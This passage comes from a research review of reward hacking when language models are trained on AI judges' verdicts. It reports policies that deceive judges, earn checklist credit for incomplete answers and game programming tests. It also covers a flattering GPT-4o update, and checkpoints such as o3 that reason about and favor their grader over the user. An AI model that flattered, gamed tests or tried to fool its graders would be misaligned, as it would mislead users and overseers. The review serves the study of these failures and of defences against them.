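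A reward based on comparisons gave a similar result. For each request, the policy wrote several answers, and each answer's reward was the share of the other answers it beat. This reward lies between 0 and 1 and always averages one half within a group, whether the answers are all good or all bad. Training with a judge that compared answers without reasoning first led to severe reward hacking. When the judge reasoned first, training produced another deceptive policy, which reached 90.8 percent in creative writing and 86.2 percent on the harder requests, close to the scores of OpenAI's o3. Training with comparisons took about six times as long, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group's size.

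It isn't clear why only the reasoning judges led to answers that also misled the reference judge. They had imitated its reasoning, so they may have inherited its weaknesses, and a policy that learned to exploit those weaknesses could also mislead the reference judge. The failure of the judges that never saw this reasoning fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Wrong answers to questions with known solutions

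In mathematics, a program can check the final answers of a policy trained only on a judge's verdicts, so no reference judge is needed. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 policies that had little room to reason on school mathematics problems, using a judge that did not see the correct solution. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at 20 percent.

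Other judges made these errors too. A panel of models from three families, which accepted an answer only if all three approved, still accepted 55 percent of the same wrong answers, and training against the panel did not solve the problem. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) similarly reports that judges without special training are easy to exploit in mathematics, and that the exploits are ordinary wrong solutions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that where the judges shared a doubt, the trained model learned to refuse to answer, and that using several judges did not prevent this.

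A judge that sees the correct solution has an easier task but still makes mistakes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked which mistake a policy will exploit first. For each type of worthless answer, they multiplied three numbers: the number of answers sampled per training step, the share of those answers that belong to the type, and the share of that type that the judge accepts. The product, which they call exposure, is the number of times per step that training rewards the exploit.

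Suppose a policy samples 256 answers per step, and 1 percent of them are a type of bad answer that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time. The exposure, meaning the expected number of accepted answers of that type per step, is 2.3. If another 4 percent are a type that the judge accepts 40 percent of the time, the exposure for that type is 4.1. The policy should therefore exploit the second type first, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

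Policies exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The type with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the type the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. Predictions recorded before training were right in 9 of 10 further runs. Judge accuracy was again misleading. Policies exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs on hard problems, but the less accurate one in only one.

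Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The reward for an accepted answer was 1 on every problem, but the incentive can vary even when the reward range is fixed, because GRPO weights each reward according to the rest of the group. By the formula that Lyu and colleagues use, an accepted exploit in a group of eight has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only accepted answer and about 0.5 if six answers are accepted.

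The 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never wrote such answers on its own, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples that included them. Worthless answers made up about a quarter of these examples in most runs, and between 3 and 3.8 percent in six of the further runs. Without this fine-tuning, the policy exploited no loopholes within 300 training steps. The results are therefore better evidence of the order in which a policy finds loopholes than of how often it would find them in practice.

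### A single rating and a checklist

A designer can ask the judge narrower questions instead of one broad one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a checklist, or rubric, of 7 to 20 criteria for each request. In one version, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program computes

reward = weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight.

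In one version, essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a checklist has two essential criteria, one important and one optional, an answer that misses only the important one scores 2.3 ÷ 3, or about 0.77. In the other version, the judge read the whole checklist and gave one rating from 1 to 10.

The baseline for both versions was a judge that gave a rating from 1 to 10 without a checklist. A program mapped every rating onto the range from 0 to 1, so a difference in range can't explain the results. The version with a checklist and one overall rating did best. Compared with the baseline, it raised scores by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

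A further test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations helps to separate the causes:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, no reward | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist written without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Checklist written with reference answers | **35.9%** |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |

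Giving the judge a good answer for comparison helped about as much as giving it a checklist. Giving it both worked better than either alone, though adding the checklist to the answer gained only about 4 points.

In the main comparison, GPT-4o mini both judged answers during training and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the HealthBench gain could come from answers that suited GPT-4o mini in particular. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because that benchmark's questions have known answers.

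### How policies exploit checklists

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science checklists, once with GPT-4o mini as the judge and once with the more accurate gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same criteria but did not influence training.

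Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the exploitation rate, which was the share, by weight, of the criteria the policy had just started to receive credit for that all three panel members rejected. If ten equally weighted criteria were new and the whole panel rejected four, the rate was 40 percent.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
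| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the policy's apparent progress late in training was therefore undeserved, even by a measure that counted only unanimous rejections. The policy's answers also got worse on HealthBench, where its score peaked at step 200 and then fell by a quarter of its earlier gain, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

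The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or merely touched on the right topic. A designer could reduce the first kind of mistake by splitting compound criteria into separate ones.

Using a stronger judge can't make up for a checklist that leaves something out. Judges preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model when they used the checklist, but preferred the original when they assessed the answers as a whole. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that many criteria only require something to be present, so longer answers with more claims get higher scores. Their evidence for this is a correlation.

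The paper also reports a warning sign that takes little compute and doesn't require the panel. A program shows the policy the checklist, samples answers, and measures how much less likely the policy would be to give those answers without the checklist. This difference shrinks as the policy learns what the checklist demands. In all four runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising to the end or almost to the end.

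Other work from 2026 changes the checklist or the way a program adds up its results:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at each training step, so the policy can't adapt to one fixed list.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in the criteria and repairs them before training.
- *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria that must hold together. With an ordinary weighted sum, an answer that names the right drug and the wrong dose can earn half the reward. If the two criteria form a group, it earns nothing for either.

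To test such remedies, researchers need to know when exploitation begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built known biases into a judge so that they could identify when reward hacking started.

### Training a second model to detect exploits

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, look for exploits before the main training begins. One language model, the Hacker, learns to write answers that a fixed reward model overrates. A small network, the Auditor, learns to recognise these answers from the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before the final score. The Hacker is also rewarded for evading the Auditor, so each has to adapt to the other.

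In the main training, the policy receives

reward × A^γ,

where A is the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine, and the exponent γ, here 2 or 3, is not a discount factor. In a test on 1,000 answers with high scores, the reward model gave genuine answers 0.91 on average and exploits 0.89. No cap on the score could have separated them. The Auditor gave them average probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, a reward of 0.9 then becomes about 0.71 for a typical genuine answer and 0.04 for a typical exploit.

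The experiments covered three kinds of exploit: agreeing with a user's mistaken objection (sycophancy), writing at unnecessary length, and passing programming tests without solving the problem. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Gaming of tests | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
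| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | **36.4%** | 78.6 | **157** | **18.4%** | **38.4%** |

The KL penalty reduced both sycophancy and helpfulness, while the Auditor reduced sycophancy further and preserved nearly all of the helpfulness. The Auditor also did better than retraining the reward model on the same exploits. But the policy still gamed 18.4 percent of the programming tasks, almost five times the rate before reinforcement learning.

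An Auditor can miss kinds of exploits it wasn't trained on. One trained on sycophancy recognised excessive length fairly well, and vice versa. Detection transferred poorly between either of these and test gaming, with scores of only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. Exploitation spread from one kind to another more easily than detection did. A Hacker trained only to game programming tests also became more sycophantic, with a sycophancy rate of 58.7 percent compared with 36.2 percent.

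The method needs access to the reward model's activations, which a designer who prompts a commercial judge doesn't have. Beigi and colleagues tested trained reward models but not prompted judges. They also point out that the Auditor can't correct faults in the preferences the reward model learned from.

The formula works as intended only if zero is the lowest possible reward. On a scale from −1 to 1, the multiplication could leave an exploit with a higher reward than an honest answer. Suppose an exploit scores 0.9 and an honest but mediocre answer scores −0.3. With the typical probabilities from the test, their audited rewards are 0.04 and −0.24. Converting the scores to a 0-to-1 scale first makes them 0.95 and 0.35, and the audited rewards are then about 0.04 and 0.28.

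### Improvements that held up

Training on a language model's verdicts has also improved answers by measures that don't depend on the training judge. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained four models on problems whose solutions are formulas, matrices or other mathematical expressions. The same solution can be written in many forms, so simple matching programs often reject correct answers. People checked 168 cases where such a program disagreed with OpenAI's o3 and found that o3 was right in 94 percent of them.

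A language model judged whether each answer matched the known solution. Models trained on these judgments improved by 7 to 18 percent on the researchers' own benchmark, by 7.5 to 17.5 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, and by 12 to 25 percent on GPQA-Diamond. These tests have fixed answers, so persuasive writing would not have raised the models' scores.

The best results came with gpt-oss-120b as the verifier, the same model that accepted deceptive answers in the Meta and Yale study. Persuasive wording can influence a comparison with a known solution much less than it can influence the rating of an essay. In a second set of experiments, Aggarwal and colleagues used a language model as a judge that reasoned about several answers and compared them. This produced better policies than an ordinary reward model, including on requests without a checkable answer.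 Training this judge on the policy's own answers worked better than prompting a larger judge.

Better test results alone don't prove that the judge's verdicts were informative. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved considerably even with spurious rewards. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* reports that rewarding a model for agreeing with its own other answers improved results as much as rewarding it for matching an answer key. In experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues, however, a strong verifier was crucial to the gains, which suggests that the verdicts' accuracy mattered.

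## Reports from deployed systems

Companies train their commercial models on many rewards at once, at a scale that outside researchers can't repeat. The companies' reports are the main evidence on whether the failures found in experiments reach real users, and on how long those failures last across releases. However, these reports rarely include a second training run that differs in only one reward, so it is harder to rule out other explanations for a failure.

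### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its models for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include both words. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI gives its account of the cause in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

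The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time it was concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. These made up 2.5 percent of responses but contained 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average other response.

That could have causes other than a reward. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, and people who choose such a personality may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. This rules out differences between tasks. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

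OpenAI does not report the number of datasets or the size of the score difference. A figure of 76.2 percent requires at least 21 datasets (16 out of 21). If creature words made no difference, 16 or more of 21 datasets would favor them only about 1.3 percent of the time. The result is less striking if OpenAI checked many rewards and picked the most suspicious one.

The comparison also can't show that the word "goblin" itself raised the score. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, which could have raised their scores. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. Either way, training makes the policy more likely to use the word, because it raises the probability of everything in a well-rewarded answer.

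OpenAI refers only to a "reward signal". It doesn't say whether an LLM judge, a trained reward model or something else produced the score, and it doesn't give the score's range. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the signal a reward model, which goes further than OpenAI's account. The goblins are good evidence of a misspecified style reward, but they may not be a case of language-model feedback. A reward model trained on people's preferences can produce the same kind of tic. When Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a policy on such a model alone, almost all its stories came to contain the word "galactic".

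### From one personality to later models

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without that prompt. For example, if the rate under the Nerdy prompt rose from 2 to 10 mentions per hundred answers, the rate without it might have risen from 0.02 to 0.1. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

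OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. Another reward or shared training data could also have raised both rates, and only a run without the Nerdy reward could rule that out. Transfer is the more likely explanation because the audit singled out the Nerdy reward.

The habit could also spread through later training. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. If some of these answers mention goblins, the next model starts out more likely to mention them, and its answers add more goblins to the next set of examples. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

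This loop weakens the protection that a bounded reward and a KL penalty can offer. Suppose a creature word raises an answer's score by only 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of an answer containing it by e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the next model is trained on that policy's answers and becomes the new reference policy, the same reward multiplies the odds by 1.65 again. The bound limits the increase in each round but not the total, so after ten rounds the odds are almost 150 times what they were at the start.

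OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Retiring the personality visibly reduced goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking, because two thirds of them had come from that setting. But GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI told Codex never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request, an instruction quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

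An instruction can stop a model from showing a habit without removing the habit from the network. Removing the reward and filtering the data address the cause more directly. However, OpenAI gives no results from a model trained after both changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

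OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards, whose relative weights shape the result. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had limited flattery.

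An invented example shows how this can happen when every score lies between −1 and 1. An honest answer gets 0.6 from the primary reward and 0.2 from the user signal. A flattering answer gets 0.3 and 0.8. The total reward is a weighted average:

| Weight of the user signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | **0.60** | 0.30 |
| 20% | **0.52** | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.44 | **0.50** |

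The order reverses when the user signal's weight passes one third. A designer who tests the signal at 20 percent would see no reversal, but a few other changes that favor agreeable answers could then cause one. Using the same bounded scale for every reward doesn't prevent this, because the scale doesn't determine the weights.

This part of the account is relevant to any combination of rewards, including one with an LLM judge. The thumbs ratings come from people. OpenAI mentions no language-model judge, and it doesn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward for new answers that no user had rated. The case is therefore not direct evidence about errors in language-model ratings, though a judge that favors agreement, as people do, could create the same pressure.

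OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the evidence doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes. Before the launch, the company had a rough comparison group because it tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But its measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so if people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a flattering model does well both in training and in the test that is supposed to catch the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its launch process, and it launched the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It later promised to add a flattery test and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the user numbers look good.

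### What developers disclose about their graders

Users could see the goblins and the flattery. If a reward taught a model to make plausible factual errors, users would find them much harder to notice, and a company that discovered the problem could keep it quiet. Published cases therefore can't show how common such failures are. Some technical reports do describe problems that developers found during training, before release.

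In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe using language-model feedback in a released model. They had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall. They then trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 of these pairs.

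Despite these precautions, the reward rose during training while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. Guo and colleagues call this reward hacking but don't identify a particular bias in the reward model. Their graph could also be explained another way, since training on general requests may have eroded the policy's programming skill while its other answers really became more helpful. Human ratings of those answers would help decide between the two explanations.

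Their main safeguard was to use preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning. Over the whole stage, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1 to 87.6 percent and its Codeforces rating from 1,746 to 2,029. The stage also included mathematics and programming tasks with rule-based rewards, so these gains don't measure the effect of the preference rewards alone. AlpacaEval also uses a language model as its judge, which may share some of the reward model's biases.

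The KL penalty could not have done much to restrain the policy. In the first stage of reinforcement learning its weight was 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty never measured the total drift. They kept most of these settings for the last stage. They add the helpfulness score to other rewards, including one between 0 and 1 for staying in a single language, but don't give the score's range, so readers can't work out how much each reward counted.

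*MiniMax-M1* (2025) gives more detail about its reward scales. For requests without a known answer, a generative reward model (a language model trained to act as a judge) compared the policy's answer with a reference answer. The reward was −1 if the policy's answer was worse, 0 if it was similar and 1 if it was better. For questions with a known answer that simple rules couldn't check, the judge used a five-grade scale.

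These judges preferred longer answers even when a concise one might have been better. Before training, the developers tried to correct this with more varied examples, examples designed to expose the bias, and changes to the model's architecture, but these measures often failed once the policy began to train. They then monitored length throughout training and adjusted the judge whenever answers grew longer without becoming more successful. They also used reward shaping, clipping and normalization to reduce the influence of extreme values, although clipping at 1 does not change scores of −1, 0 and 1, as in Pong.

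Among these reports, *MiniMax-M1* comes closest to describing a bounded language-model reward in a large training run. The bound did not remove the bias toward longer answers, but it may have limited the damage, because extra length stops raising the reward once an answer is long enough to beat the reference reliably. This is a guess, since *MiniMax-M1* doesn't compare bounded with unbounded scores.

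*Echo-N1* (2025), a paper on training models for empathetic conversation, reports that with an ordinary reward model that output a single score, the policy's answers grew to the maximum length within a few steps. The developers attribute this to the reward model's training data. With a generative judge, reward grew more slowly and steadily, which they interpret as a sign that the policy was not exploiting the judge. The difference in answer length is informative, but steady growth in reward is weak evidence of real improvement, since a policy can also exploit a judge gradually.

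The developers of Qwen3 prompted an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to score answers against a reference answer, and used a trained reward model when they had no reference. In *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), they credit well-designed rules with preventing reward hacking. They describe the model-based scores without giving their range.

### A judge that can only take reward away

The language-model judge in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a narrower role, which is to look for signs of reward hacking. The policy writes changes to software, and a program tests them in a separate environment so that the policy can't interfere with the checking. If the tests pass, the judge reads the code, and any submission it classifies as a successful hack gets zero reward.

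A bad submission earns a reward only if it gets past both the tests and the judge. If the tests wrongly pass 5 percent of bad submissions and the judge misses a fifth of those, 1 percent earn a reward. Training will favor that 1 percent, so using both checks reduces the opportunity for exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. The developers also used judges to look for faults in the tasks, such as tests that gave different grades to nearly identical code.

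As with the Auditor's multiplier, zero works as a penalty only if it is the lowest possible reward. On a scale from −1 to 1, a designer should give detected hacks −1.

### Models that reason about their grader

In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI writes that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what would satisfy their grader, without special prompting. It cites system cards (developers' reports on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and a preview of GPT-5.6. "Grader" can mean a reward model in training, the scoring of a test or a monitor of a deployed model, so these cases do not all involve language-model rewards.

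A policy that infers that its grader rewards correct code may simply write correct code, so reasoning about a grader isn't an exploit in itself. The danger is greater when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the model o3 increasingly favored the grader over the user in such conflicts as training progressed.

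This reasoning could also make exploits harder to predict. Lyu and colleagues predicted exploits from a sample of answers a policy already wrote. A policy that infers what the judge will accept could write a kind of answer that never appeared in the sample.
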